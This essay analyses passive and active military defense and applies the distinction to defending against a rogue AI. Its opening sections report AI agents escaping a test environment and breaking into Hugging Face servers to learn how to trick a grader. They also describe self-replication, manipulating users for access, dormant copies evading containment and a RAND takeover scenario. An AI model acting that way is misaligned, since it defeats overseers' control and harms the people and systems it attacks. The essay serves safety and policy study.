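# Passive and active defense in military doctrine and their application to rogue AI

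## Passive defense, active defense and the problem of a rogue AI

An air base can protect its parked aircraft from missiles in two ways. It can operate a battery of interceptors, whose crew watches a radar and tries to destroy incoming missiles in the air. It can also keep each aircraft in a concrete shelter, so that a missile that gets past the battery bursts on the roof instead of the aircraft. The shelter doesn't affect the missile's flight, but it reduces the damage.

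In 2026 Iranian missiles and drones struck several American bases in the Middle East. American and allied crews fired hundreds of missiles from the Patriot, a mobile interceptor system, to stop them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ACE's Defensive Blind Spot* (2026). Some attacks got through. On March 27 a missile destroyed an E-3, a radar and command aircraft worth up to $500 million, that was parked in the open at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. In Army Times' *Calls for tougher US bunkers, hangars go back years, analysts say* (2026), Tom Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, said that one missile that scatters small bombs may wreck several aircraft in the open, but an attacker needs a separate missile for each shelter. He put the price of the missile at $20 million and that of the shelter at $5 million. Neither shelters nor interceptors give complete protection,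 since a heavy warhead can still break through a roof and an army has a limited number of interceptor batteries.

Active defense is direct action to destroy, divert or weaken an attack, and in some usages it also includes limited counterattack. Passive defense covers all other defensive measures, such as hardening (making a target able to withstand a hit), dispersal (spreading assets out so that one hit destroys few of them), concealment, warning and repair. Active defense doesn't have to involve explosives. For example, jamming a drone's radio link counts as active because it interferes with the attack itself. A plywood decoy on the runway is passive, even though it is meant to fool the attacker.

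The division between passive and active defense also applies beyond attacks on air bases. Some AI researchers hope passive measures could protect against an AI that has escaped human control.

### What a rogue AI is

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control and against human interests. A program that makes dangerous mistakes is faulty but not rogue if its operators can switch it off at will. An AI that a criminal gang directs against a hospital is not rogue either, because the gang controls it, although the hospital may be unable to distinguish it from a rogue AI.

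Governments and researchers more often write about "loss of control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of the term. Some authors reserve it for an AI more intelligent than people, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. Some assume that people could never regain control, and others leave that open. The survey proposes a scale from incidents that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction.

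*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between accidental and adversarial loss of control. Loss of control is accidental when, for example, a society grows so dependent on AI systems that it is no longer willing to switch them off. It is adversarial when an AI intentionally undermines human control. Only the adversarial kind involves a rogue AI, and military vocabulary makes sense for that kind because the AI can adapt to whatever the defenders do.

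An AI can act against human interests without hating humans or having any view about them. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little or no human oversight) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that outside investigators concluded the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test, so that they could trick it.

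That incident falls short of the worst fears. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four kinds of activity that people tend to confuse. AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and have also broken out of the places where their developers confined them. A full escape and infiltration of an organization by an AI acting as an insider remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be near.

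### How a rogue AI might do harm

The most direct route is a cyberattack, since an AI already works through computers. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 scientists broadly expected strong hacking abilities to spread within months to many more AI models, including some that anyone can download. More than 100 specialists discussed the statement, which sets out research priorities.

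A cyberattack can turn into physical sabotage, because computers run so much machinery. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American policy research organization, built around this possibility. In the fictional scenario, AI agents seize autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

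Biological weapons are a less direct danger. Several AI developers report that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of people misusing their models to make such weapons, and the Singapore document warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. That warning concerns human attackers. A rogue AI could use the same knowledge, but it would need automated equipment or people to do the physical work.

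A rogue AI might manipulate people into helping it. Stix and colleagues warn that a future AI could talk poorly informed users into giving it more access than it should have. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe manipulating people as a way around security measures that an AI cannot defeat technically. They doubt this would always work. Persuasion can fail, and each attempt gives someone a chance to notice and raise the alarm.

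### How a rogue AI differs from a human enemy

An air force that loses a pilot has to train another, but a trained AI model can be duplicated by copying its weights, a very large file of numbers, to other suitable computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports controlled tests in which AI agents tried to copy themselves to other machines. The most capable models may need specialized equipment that is hard to obtain. Copying also means that shutting down the running AI may not defeat it. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI under containment might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and that these could start up again once the defenders relaxed.

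Copies can also work together quickly. In the Hugging Face attack, some 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. After one agent devised a way to get data out of the company's servers, hundreds of others were using it within hours, faster than any human gang recruits. Gruetzemacher concedes that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

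Identifying the attacker is another problem. Radar can usually trace a ballistic missile back to its launch site, but an intrusion into a computer network often leaves no such evidence, and those best placed to recognize a rogue AI may not notice it. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. When news of the breach came out, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had touched OpenAI's data. Anthropic, another leading developer, also conceded that experimental models had got onto the wider web without its knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026).

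Even after defenders have identified a rogue AI, they may not know what it wants. In the RAND exercise, officials and analysts faced an AI that did not communicate and had no known motives, and they asked for analysis of its psychology before choosing a response. By contrast, diplomats usually have at least a rough idea of what a hostile state would accept.

Some of the differences favor the defenders. An AI needs data centers, networks and electricity, and for now people build and run nearly all of them. Gruetzemacher bases a whole response plan on this dependence. But people have to decide to cut off the power, and do it in time.

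### Timely decisions

A timely decision is one that someone must make between the first sign of an attack and the moment it does its damage. That interval can be a few minutes for a missile or several weeks for a slowly spreading disease, but its length matters less than whether the protection depends on someone using it well. A Patriot crew makes a timely decision because it has to identify an incoming missile and fire before the missile lands. The decision to build a shelter is not timely in this sense, however important it is, because the people who ordered the shelter made it years before the attack, when they had ample time to deliberate and correct their mistakes.

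To act in time, people have to notice that something is wrong, work out roughly what it is, agree on a response and carry it out. Failing at any step leaves them as exposed as if they had never tried, and those who fear a rogue AI tend to expect trouble at every step.

OpenAI's week of ignorance illustrates the problem of noticing. Agreement may be harder still. In the RAND exercise, which researchers ran four times in 2025 with groups that included current and former US officials, the players had to advise the President before anyone knew who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both. The players learned who was responsible only after a week of game time. The script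 set that delay, so it isn't evidence that a real investigation would take as long, although the one in the Hugging Face case also took about a week.

Even after leaders agree to act, they may struggle to carry out the decision. The players were unsure whether the United States could shut down large numbers of vulnerable machines, or which ones it should unplug first. For the gravest incidents, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down electric power and industrial production, which would be catastrophic for the people who depend on them. A leader with uncertain evidence has strong reason to delay such measures.

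All this makes passive defense attractive. A concrete roof gives the same protection whoever fired the missile, even if commanders haven't yet decided how to respond. Smith and colleagues report that their players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be worth taking whoever the attacker turned out to be, including stronger cyberdefenses for critical infrastructure and military systems. Vermeer and Heitzenrater go further and hope for safeguards based on limits of physics and mathematics, which no amount of intelligence can overcome. If such protection were in place before a rogue AI appeared, the speed and quality of human decisions during an attack might matter much less.

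After the Hugging Face attack, Zahra Timsah, who runs a company that sells AI governance software, said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that monitoring an agent's behavior after the fact was no longer enough. She said safeguards should be like a car's seat belt, air bags and brakes: "It should be there before the car starts driving." All three are in the car beforehand, but they depend on different things in a crash. A fastened seat belt holds the passenger without anyone doing anything. An air bag needs a sensor to set it off at the right instant, and brakes help only if the driver sees the obstacle and presses the pedal in time.

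Passive defense is mixed in the same way. A shelter and an air-raid siren are both passive, but the siren saves only those who hear it and take cover. The first question is therefore whether passive measures really need no timely decision and, if only some of them work without one, how a planner can tell which.

The second question is which proposed defenses against a rogue AI would still work if nobody made a decision in time. You can't tell from the labels alone, because Gruetzemacher's examples of resilience, meaning protection built in advance, include some that depend on a human decision. Hardware that blocks any command to an autonomous machine without the right cryptographic authorization is one of the examples, but so are physical switches for quickly shutting down energy infrastructure, which a person has to throw.

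## How military doctrine separates active from passive defense

Armed forces write doctrine, a body of official guidance, so that their units plan and fight in compatible ways. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the country's most senior officers, issue the doctrine that all the services share. Their *Doctrine for the Unified Defense of the United States Against Air Attack* (1982) defines active air defense as direct defensive action against attacking aircraft or missiles, including the use of fighters, interceptor missiles, anti-aircraft guns and jamming. It defines passive air defense as "all measures, other than active defense," that minimize the effects of hostile air action, such as cover, concealment, camouflage, deception, dispersion and protective construction.

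Passive defense is defined as whatever active defense leaves out, so its measures needn't have much in common. Paint that hides a hangar, concrete that protects it and a spare hangar ten miles away work quite differently, and they are grouped together only because none of them acts against the attacking bomber.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Publication 3-01, 2017) still defines passive defense as all defensive measures that are not active, but it lists more of them. The list now starts with detection and warning. In 1982, warning belonged to air defense as a whole and was classed as neither active nor passive. A diagram adds mobility, redundancy (spare copies of vital equipment), reconstitution (restoring a unit after an attack) and protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

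The 2017 wording also doesn't clearly separate active from passive defense. The Joint Chiefs define active air and missile defense as "direct defensive actions" to destroy or nullify a threat or reduce its effectiveness. They define air and missile defense as a whole in the same words, but with "active and passive" inserted after "direct", so directness can't be what separates the two. Purpose doesn't separate them either, since active measures "reduce" the effectiveness of a threat and passive ones "minimize" it. Someone could argue from these definitions alone that a concrete shelter is an active defense.

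The distinction depends mainly on a rule in the planning chapter, under which passive measures involve no weapons or other active means "against specific inbound threats". The words "active means" make the rule partly circular, but the rest gives a clear enough test of whether the defender is using something against a particular incoming aircraft or missile.

The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition on April 6, 2023, which doesn't seem to have changed the distinction between active and passive defense. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists the changes the service made to its own manual after comparing it with the new joint text. It mentions a relabeled diagram and a changed word in the definition of combat identification, but nothing about active or passive defense.

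NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) describes passive defense directly, as the physical protection of people, important installations and equipment, rather than as whatever active defense leaves out. It also states more bluntly than American doctrine that passive measures don't involve using weapons, whether or not a specific threat is inbound.

The distinction between active and passive defense is easier to understand as a division of responsibility. In an American theater of war, a single area air defense commander coordinates the fighters and interceptors, because crews who fire without coordination may waste missiles or shoot down their own side's aircraft. Every commander is responsible for passive defense, and a unit can dig a trench without clearance from an air defense headquarters. Warning is an exception, because the area air defense commander has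 to provide it for everyone.

### Where counterattack belongs

A defender can also attack the launcher instead of the missile, and the doctrines disagree about whether that is defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for Joint Theater Missile Defense* (1996), which covers missiles aimed at targets outside the continental United States, treats such attacks as separate from both active and passive defense. Active defense destroys missiles in flight and the aircraft that carry them. "Attack operations" destroy launchers, missile stocks and command posts, preferably before anything has taken off. A fourth element, the communications and intelligence network, connects the other three.

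All of this was in use during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel. A special communications link carried American launch warnings to the Israeli authorities, giving people up to five minutes to take shelter. American crews brought Patriot batteries to shoot the missiles down. Coalition aircraft searched western Iraq for mobile launchers day and night. By early February the hunt seemed to be having some effect, although the coalition hadn't confirmed the destruction of a single mobile launcher. From February 19 the aircraft also dropped mines where the coalition thought the launchers operated. In the terms of the 1996 doctrine, taking shelter was passive defense, firing Patriots was active defense, and hunting the launchers was attack operations.

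In 2007 the Joint Chiefs of Staff merged this doctrine into Joint Publication 3-01. The 2017 edition classifies attack operations as "offensive counterair", along with fighter sweeps and the suppression of enemy air defenses. NATO does the same. But the Joint Chiefs also use a broader category, "integrated air and missile defense", which combines defensive measures with attack operations, so a raid on a launcher can be classified as both offense and part of missile defense.

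The US Defense Department's general dictionary long defined active defense differently, as "limited offensive action and counterattacks" to deny the enemy a contested area or position. This definition comes from ground combat and fits an infantry battalion retaking a hill, but not a Patriot crew, which practices active defense in the air defense sense without counterattacking anyone. The dictionary defined passive defense as measures that limit damage "without the intention of taking the initiative". People who argue about active defense often mean different things by the term, and this confusion later spread to computer security.

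### Older and rival meanings

The idea that a good defense must include attack is much older than air defense. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described defense as parrying a blow and said its distinguishing feature was waiting for that blow. But he thought a defender who only waited would not really be fighting, since only the attacker would be waging war. He called defense "a shield made up of well-directed blows". He saw waiting as one phase of defense and thought a commander who never got past it would lose.

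China's government still calls its military strategy active defense. Mao Zedong developed the idea in 1936, when he criticized Communist commanders for trying to hold every inch of territory against the Nationalist armies encircling them. He wanted them to give ground, draw the enemy in and destroy isolated units, and he considered purely passive defense no real defense. The official formula today is that China will not attack unless it is attacked, but will then surely counterattack. This allows offensives in particular campaigns within a strategy that counts as defensive overall.

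Active Defense also became the name of a different idea, the method in the US Army's main field manual of 1976, FM 100-5, for defending West Germany against a Soviet invasion. Commanders were to keep few troops in reserve, thin out the quiet sectors, rush tank and anti-tank units sideways into the path of the main attack, and wear it down by firing from one prepared position after another.

The Army replaced Active Defense in the 1980s with AirLand Battle, which gave more weight to maneuver and to strikes deep behind the front. According to *Dupuy's Verities*, a collection of articles from the Dupuy Institute, a military history research organization, Army critics had objected that Active Defense was passive and too preoccupied with firepower. They called it passive because the enemy would have kept the initiative, even though the defenders would have been shooting from the first hour, which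 counts as active by the standards of air defense. The Dupuy Institute thinks the critics overlooked the doctrine's political purpose, which was to convince West Germans that NATO could stop an invasion near the border without using nuclear weapons.

Civilians between the world wars used the words more narrowly. French officials distinguished the guns and fighters that fought enemy bombers from *défense passive*, the protection of the population, and a 1935 law required the whole country to organize it. Britain called the same work air raid precautions. It began planning them in 1924, and a 1937 act required local authorities to draw up plans. By the outbreak of war in 1939, Britain had volunteer wardens, gas masks, shelters, sirens and nightly blackouts in its towns.

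In this usage, soldiers and airmen carried out active defense by fighting the bombers, while mayors, wardens and householders did everything else, which was passive defense. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions later gave this distinction legal weight by protecting civil defense workers who run shelters, blackouts and warning services, but not anti-aircraft gun crews.

### Hard cases

The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) acknowledges that its categories can overlap, since a raid on an enemy missile site can fall under more than one, and adds that the finer distinctions hardly change how crews operate. Those distinctions matter more to someone who wants to learn from a measure's label how it works.

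The Joint Chiefs have had the most trouble classifying jamming, which uses radio signals to blind an attacker's sensors or cut its communications. In 1982 they counted all electronic countermeasures as active, and in 1996 they listed electronic warfare under both headings. By 2017 they acknowledged that telling active from passive electronic warfare "can be difficult" and offered a rule of thumb. Electronic warfare is generally active if it is meant to defeat specific inbound threats, and passive if it is persistent and works against many. By this rule, jamming one approaching drone's radio link is active, while running a jammer all day over an ammunition depot to confuse any drone that comes near would be passive, although both interfere with the drone in the same way.

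This rule of thumb is the closest these texts come to separating active from passive defense by timing, because a persistent jammer is already running when the drone arrives. But the Joint Chiefs apply it only to electronic warfare, and a later passage in the 2017 edition counts jammers as contributing to active defense.

Decoys can also be either passive or active. A plywood decoy is passive because it stands in place for weeks and may draw fire from anyone. A flare that a pilot releases to lure away a heat-seeking missile is active because it burns for seconds and is meant for that missile.

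Smoke gets different treatment from flares, without much justification. The Joint Chiefs put it under camouflage and concealment, which are passive defenses. That makes sense when troops hide a bridge in smoke all morning, but smoke released only because a guided bomb is on its way does much the same job as a flare.

A warning radar only produces information, which a Patriot crew may use to aim and a town may use to sound its sirens. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accordingly listed warning in three places in 1996: among the passive measures, among the contributors to active defense, and in the communications network. NATO treats early warning as passive and detection as a step in active defense, so one radar can fall into both categories. The 1982 approach of assigning warning to air defense as a whole was simpler.

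Anti-drone nets have become common in the war in Ukraine, where both armies hang them over roads and gun positions. Although a net physically stops a drone, by tangling its propellers or setting off its warhead too early, it is passive under the weapons rule because nobody uses it against a specific drone. A concrete roof that stops a bomb is passive for the same reason. A net that a soldier fires from a launcher at an approaching drone is active, because the defender sends it at the attacker instead of letting the attacker run into it.

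Minefields are hard to classify as active or passive. Under NATO's wording a mine can't be passive, since passive measures don't involve weapons. The American rule is less clear, because a soldier who buries a mine isn't aiming it at any specific inbound threat. In 1996 the Joint Chiefs listed mines scattered in a launcher's operating area under attack operations, which seems reasonable for mines in enemy territory but doesn't tell us how to classify a minefield in front of one's own trenches. That minefield is active in its effect, because it destroys attackers, but once soldiers have laid and armed it, it needs no further decision from anyone.

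### What the line separates

In most of these cases, doctrine classes a measure as active if it acts on the attack and passive if it changes the target's exposure, meaning how easily an attacker can find and hit the target, how much a hit destroys and how long the damage lasts. Interceptors and flares act on the attack. Camouflage, dispersal, concrete and repair crews change the exposure, as does stealth, which both NATO and the U.S. Air Force class as passive because it makes an aircraft harder to detect. Warning and the permanent jammer do not fit this distinction well, and they are also the cases on which the texts contradict one another or themselves.

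None of the definitions mentions when anyone has to make a decision. The old dictionary's phrase about initiative comes close, but it concerns whether the defender tries to seize control of the fight, and a defender who doesn't try may still have to make urgent choices. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge in their guidance on carrying out passive defense that many passive measures rely heavily on warning, but they don't use this to classify the measures. Both categories include measures that work without anyone making a decision during the attack (a minefield is active, a concrete roof passive) and measures that protect people only if someone responds in time (a Patriot battery is active, an air-raid siren passive).

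## How passive measures limit damage

An aircraft in flight protects itself with speed, agility or stealth, and it loses all three when it lands. RAND's *Snakes in the Eagle's Nest*, a history of ground attacks on air bases, describes a parked aircraft as "triflingly easy to destroy" compared with most other targets on the ground. Attackers struck airfields in at least 26 conflicts between 1914 and 2014, including a four-day war between Honduras and El Salvador.

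That long record makes air bases a good example of how passive measures work. Concrete, distance, camouflage, spare runways and repair crews protect a base in different ways, but they all make the attacker either use more weapons for the same result or learn something it would not otherwise need to know.

### Hardening and dispersal

Hardening means a bomb must land closer to a parked aircraft to wreck it with blast and fragments. The simplest form is a revetment, a wall of earth, brick or sandbags around three sides of the aircraft. It stops fragments from a near miss and keeps an explosion in one parking place from spreading to the next. In May 1965, American munitions exploded by accident at Bien Hoa, an air base in South Vietnam, destroying 14 aircraft and damaging 31 more.

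A shelter adds a roof and doors. Later American shelters of the Cold War had 18 inches of concrete overhead and a concrete door a foot thick. They could withstand near misses from big bombs, as well as submunitions, the small bombs that a larger weapon scatters over a wide area. In a 1968 budget statement, US defense secretary Robert McNamara promised "excellent protection against anything but a direct hit by a conventional bomb". Vick and Ashby quote the statement in *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a survey of seventy years of RAND research.

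Aircraft shelters change which weapons an attacker needs. In 1966, RAND researchers calculated that a modified Soviet SS-4 missile could scatter about 9,000 submunitions, each weighing a little over half a pound. These would be efficient against a field of unprotected aircraft but would do very little against shelters, so the attacker would need at least one large, accurate weapon for every shelter.

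Saudi Arabia built shelters with far thicker walls and roofs, and Switzerland and North Korea put aircraft inside mountains. Bombs can hardly reach an aircraft in a mountain, but they may be able to block the exit. NATO attacked the entrances of one such complex in Kosovo in 1999.

Dispersal also limits damage, by putting empty space between aircraft. The Royal Air Force used it on Malta in the Second World War, spreading its aircraft among dozens of parking spots and linking two airfields with taxiways so that aircraft could use either. Spreading a force over many bases also makes the attacker watch more airfields and crater more runways to stop the same number of aircraft. According to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA, 2002), Sweden's planners thought hardening was fruitless and relied on dispersal instead. They used stretches of highway as runways and sent mobile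 crews to refuel and rearm the aircraft.

Most of the cost of dispersal is staff. When RAND estimated in 1952 what it would cost to spread a wing of B-36 bombers over three bases, the extra staff added more than the extra runways. The US Air Force's current version of dispersal is Agile Combat Employment, which *Operational Imperative* (Lynch, Costello et al., 2023) describes as operating from clusters of locations rather than from a few very large airfields. Agile Combat Employment also involves moving aircraft around, which someone has to order, but aircraft that already stand apart are harder to destroy even if no one gives an order.

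### Concealment and deception

Unlike concealment and deception, a concrete roof still protects an aircraft when the attacker knows exactly where it is.

The British used deception effectively in the Second World War. At night they set out lamps in fields a mile or two from real airfields to imitate a badly blacked-out runway, and when German bombs fell there, crews set fire to piles of scrap lumber and old tires by remote control. For daytime they built false airfields with hangars and dummy aircraft. German bombers attacked the decoys 440 times and the real airfields 430 times, so about half of the raids hit nothing of value. Staff at the real airfields also laid out canvas paintings of bomb craters, with separate versions for sunny and cloudy days, to persuade German reconnaissance crews that the raids had worked. The paintings fooled many British pilots, who asked the control tower for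 permission to abort their landings.

Hiding a whole air base is much harder now that satellites photograph it, and an enemy may have studied it for years. A base can still sometimes hide smaller details, such as which of its shelters hold aircraft. American forces have also had to rethink how they hide their troops and headquarters. *The US military's next significant challenge* (Sampson, 2026) reports a senior officer's view that Iran's attacks on American bases had exposed ways of fighting that were becoming outdated.

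### Redundancy and repair

Vick and Ashby recommend treating an air base as a system that takes in aircraft, people, fuel and munitions and produces missions. A sheltered fighter is no use if the only runway is cratered or the fuel has burned, so a base needs spare runways and fuel.

A second runway, or a taxiway long enough to serve as one, forces an attacker to do the whole job of closing a runway twice. RAND researchers in the 1960s counted a runway as closed only if the craters left no strip 50 feet wide that was long enough for an emergency takeoff. In Vietnam, bombs from the F-111A landed about 100 feet apart on average, so a single pass could easily leave a usable strip.

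Repair limits how long damage keeps a target out of use. In October 1942 Japanese aircraft and warships bombarded Henderson Field, the American airfield on the Pacific island of Guadalcanal, and hit it 53 times within 48 hours. US Navy construction crews had trucks loaded with gravel waiting, and the field was never out of use for more than four hours. An enemy trying to keep such a runway shut has to hit it every four hours, whereas one successful raid every two days would be enough if repairs took two days.

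Repairing a base takes practice and stockpiled equipment and materials. CSBA's list for a single base includes loaders, dump trucks, concrete saws and several hundred tons of gravel, concrete and sand. In the mid-1980s the US Air Force blew up sections of runway at Spangdahlem, a base in West Germany, to test whether it could keep flying. With extra equipment, people and training, the base kept flying, but at a much lower rate. RAND's computer simulations from the same period had worse results. In them, Soviet-bloc aircraft raided each American base in Europe three times in the first week of a war. The raids destroyed 50 of the force's 120 aircraft, and it flew 675 missions instead of 1,075.

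### A worked example

Suppose an enemy fires twenty missiles at a base with forty aircraft, and all the missiles arrive. The aircraft stand in the open in four groups of ten, and the enemy aims five missiles at each group. Each missile has a probability of 0.8 of destroying its whole group. A group survives only if all five missiles fail, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. On average the base loses 39.99 of its forty aircraft. Most of the missiles add little, because one per group would have destroyed 32 aircraft on average.

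Suppose the same forty aircraft are in forty of eighty identical shelters. The enemy can see all the shelters but not what is in them, so it picks twenty at random and fires one missile at each. Half of the shelters contain an aircraft and 0.8 of the missiles succeed, so the expected loss is 20 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8 aircraft. The actual loss will be between six and ten about four times in five.

| Where the forty aircraft are | Expected loss to twenty missiles | Missiles needed to destroy 32 on average |
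|---|---|---|
| Four open groups of ten | 39.99 | 4 |
| Forty shelters, or forty widely separated spots, with one aircraft in each | 16 | 40 |
| Eighty shelters, half of them empty, and the enemy knows which | 16 | 40 |
| Eighty shelters, half of them empty, and the enemy doesn't know which | 8 | 80 |

Most of the improvement comes from limiting each missile to one aircraft instead of ten. The empty shelters then halve the remaining loss, but only while the enemy can't tell them from the full ones. A spy who found out which were which would raise the loss from eight aircraft to sixteen. At Shugart's figure of $20 million per missile, the enemy pays $2.5 million per aircraft to destroy 32 in the open and $50 million per aircraft to destroy eight in shelters.

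The example assumes that there are no interceptors, that the enemy fires everything at once without checking the results, and that a missile that breaks a shelter always destroys the aircraft inside and never harms the shelter next door. It gives a missile the same chance of success against concrete as against a group in the open, which favors the attacker. If the concrete cut that chance to 0.4, the expected loss would fall to four. It also assumes that missiles succeed or fail independently, but in a real war the same type of warhead might get through every roof or none.

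The example also leaves out the possibility that the enemy changes targets. As shelters get stronger, runways and fuel tanks become more attractive targets, and if those are hit, a base that has lost only eight aircraft may still be unable to launch the other 32. An enemy with enough missiles can also keep firing at the shelters, and another twenty missiles at untouched ones would destroy eight more aircraft.

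### The record from 1967 to 1991

Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 came close to the first case in the example. At 8:45 on the morning of June 5, Israeli aircraft struck nine Egyptian bases at once, bombing and strafing the aircraft on the ground. They also broke up the runways with special bombs so that the surviving aircraft couldn't take off. According to CSBA, Egypt lost more than a hundred aircraft in the first hour and 300, half of its air force, within five hours. Strikes on Syria, Jordan and Iraq brought the day's total to about 400.

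Other air forces learned from this, and NATO countries started building shelters, stocking runway repair equipment and preparing more bases. When Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel again in 1973, Israeli aircraft attacked Arab air bases but were far less effective at destroying aircraft or closing runways. CSBA attributes this to the shelters and repair equipment, but doesn't give loss figures. Other conditions had also changed. Egypt and Syria started the war, so Israel no longer had the advantage of surprise, and its pilots had to fly through much stronger missile defenses. The 1973 war is good evidence that the full set of measures helped, but it can't show how much the shelters contributed.

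The effect of shelters is easier to isolate in Vietnam, because the enemy, weapons and bases stayed the same. In 1968 rockets and mortars destroyed or damaged more than 500 American aircraft, about three times as many as before. The Air Force responded by building 373 steel and concrete shelters by 1970. In several documented cases, rockets or mortar rounds hit these shelters without penetrating them. But the rockets were small and unguided, so this was an easy test of the shelters.

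Iraq faced a much harder test in 1991. It had hundreds of shelters on 17 air bases, many far more massive than NATO's, and the American-led coalition attacked them with guided bombs. McNamara's direct hit had been rare luck for an unguided bomb but was routine for a guided one, so protection now depended almost entirely on the thickness of the roof. The coalition usually needed a 2,000-pound-class bomb to break in.

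Even so, the coalition destroyed or damaged 151 Iraqi aircraft on the ground in about six weeks, counting those in the open and those in shelters, compared with Israel's 400 in a day. It needed at least one heavy guided bomb and a flight over the target for each sheltered aircraft, and it could make those flights because it controlled the sky. But the aircraft that survived were of little use to Iraq. They never attacked an American air base, and many of their pilots fled to Iran.

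### American bases in the 2026 Iran war

From 1991 until Iran's attacks in 2026, the United States fought without a serious air attack on its bases, and it got used to parking aircraft close together in the open.

*The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates the damage to American bases at $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion. American and allied forces intercepted up to 90 percent of the missiles and drones, but Iran fired thousands, and those that got through did the damage. The Washington Post identified 228 damaged structures from satellite images. CSIS estimated the cost of 122 structures from its own images and scaled the result up, assuming that the others were a similar mix of buildings. CSIS thinks the true cost is probably higher, because outsiders have limited access to satellite images of the bases. The images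 show precise hits, with no stray craters, on sites that Iran had had decades to identify. Most of the buildings were unusable afterward.

Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026) reports that Iran damaged dozens of American aircraft, including radar and refueling aircraft that are scarce and slow to replace. Some were parked in the open in predictable places. CSIS cites 42 aircraft lost or damaged, most of them drones, but that count covers the whole war, not only losses at the bases.

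Despite this damage, CSIS found little evidence that the attacks seriously restricted American operations. Brookings agrees that Iran didn't stop the United States from fighting, but notes that commanders had to evacuate many more places than Iran hit. It also expects Russia or China to do much worse with their larger arsenals. So the war is stronger evidence of how much damage an attack does to a base with little concrete than of whether more concrete would change a war's outcome. CSIS does credit evacuation and cover with keeping American casualties low, although Iran aimed at barracks, gyms and dining halls. Peck (2026) reports in *Under threat of air strikes, US looks to bolster base infrastructure* that Air Force officials have since admitted that the troops' housing in the region was "never designed for the threat environment now arriving overhead". The Air Force is considering printing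 stronger buildings in concrete.

### The dispute over shelters

In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States and its NATO allies spent tens of billions of dollars protecting air bases, and by the end of the Cold War the United States had built about 1,000 shelters in Europe and Asia. After the Spangdahlem exercise, the Air Force drew up a much larger program, which proved unaffordable as defense budgets fell. Most of the interest in protecting air bases faded when the Soviet Union collapsed.

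China, by contrast, has built more than 3,000 aircraft shelters at its military airfields, according to *Concrete Sky*, a 2025 report from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. That is enough for the vast majority of its combat aircraft. More than 800 of the shelters are hardened, up from about 370 in the early 2010s. The rest are ordinary sheds that would hardly slow a bomb, but they hide what is inside. In the worked example, hiding the aircraft had the same effect as halving the enemy's missiles.

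Over the same period the United States added two hardened shelters and 41 unhardened ones within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, excluding South Korea. Walton estimates that China would therefore need fewer shots to knock out the airfields of the United States and its allies than they would need to knock out China's. The gap is about 25 percent if American forces can use bases in Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Taiwan, and 88 percent if they can use only those in Japan. Walton, who argues for more shelters, calculated these figures from satellite images, not combat data.

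Zeigler, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Progress on Air Base Defense* that from 2019 to 2024 the United States spent an average of $1.2 billion a year on active defense of air bases, such as interceptors, $0.8 billion on passive defense, and another $0.3 billion on building new bases or hardening old ones in the Pacific. The Air Force repeatedly delayed buying passive defenses until the 2024 budget year because no one inside the service advocated strongly for them. CSIS's estimate of the damage in the Middle East equals five to twelve years of passive defense spending at that rate.

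Air Force leaders have disagreed about whether to harden bases with concrete. In 2022, Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the service, supported hardening the Pacific bases. A year later, the general in charge of the Air Force in the Pacific said he didn't consider it cost-effective.

Studies of base defense reach different conclusions about passive measures. Lynch and colleagues, who studied the defense of American bases against Chinese and Russian missiles, concluded that passive measures were the most cost-effective way to make the bases more resilient. Alan Vick, who co-wrote that study, found with Ashby that there was no cheap way to defend an air base and that neither active nor passive defense was consistently better.

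The two findings are compatible because the first is about passive measures as a group against a particular threat, while the second covers different threats over seventy years. Neither is enough to decide whether the Air Force should buy shelters in particular.

Shugart and Walton (2025) argue in *The United States Can't Afford to Not Harden its Air Bases* that the United States should harden its air bases. They calculate that giving up one new fighter a year would pay for twenty shelters a year in the western Pacific. At that price, the eighty shelters in the worked example cost as much as four fighters and save about 32 in a single attack, so they repay their cost if the chance of such an attack during their lifetime is greater than one in eight.

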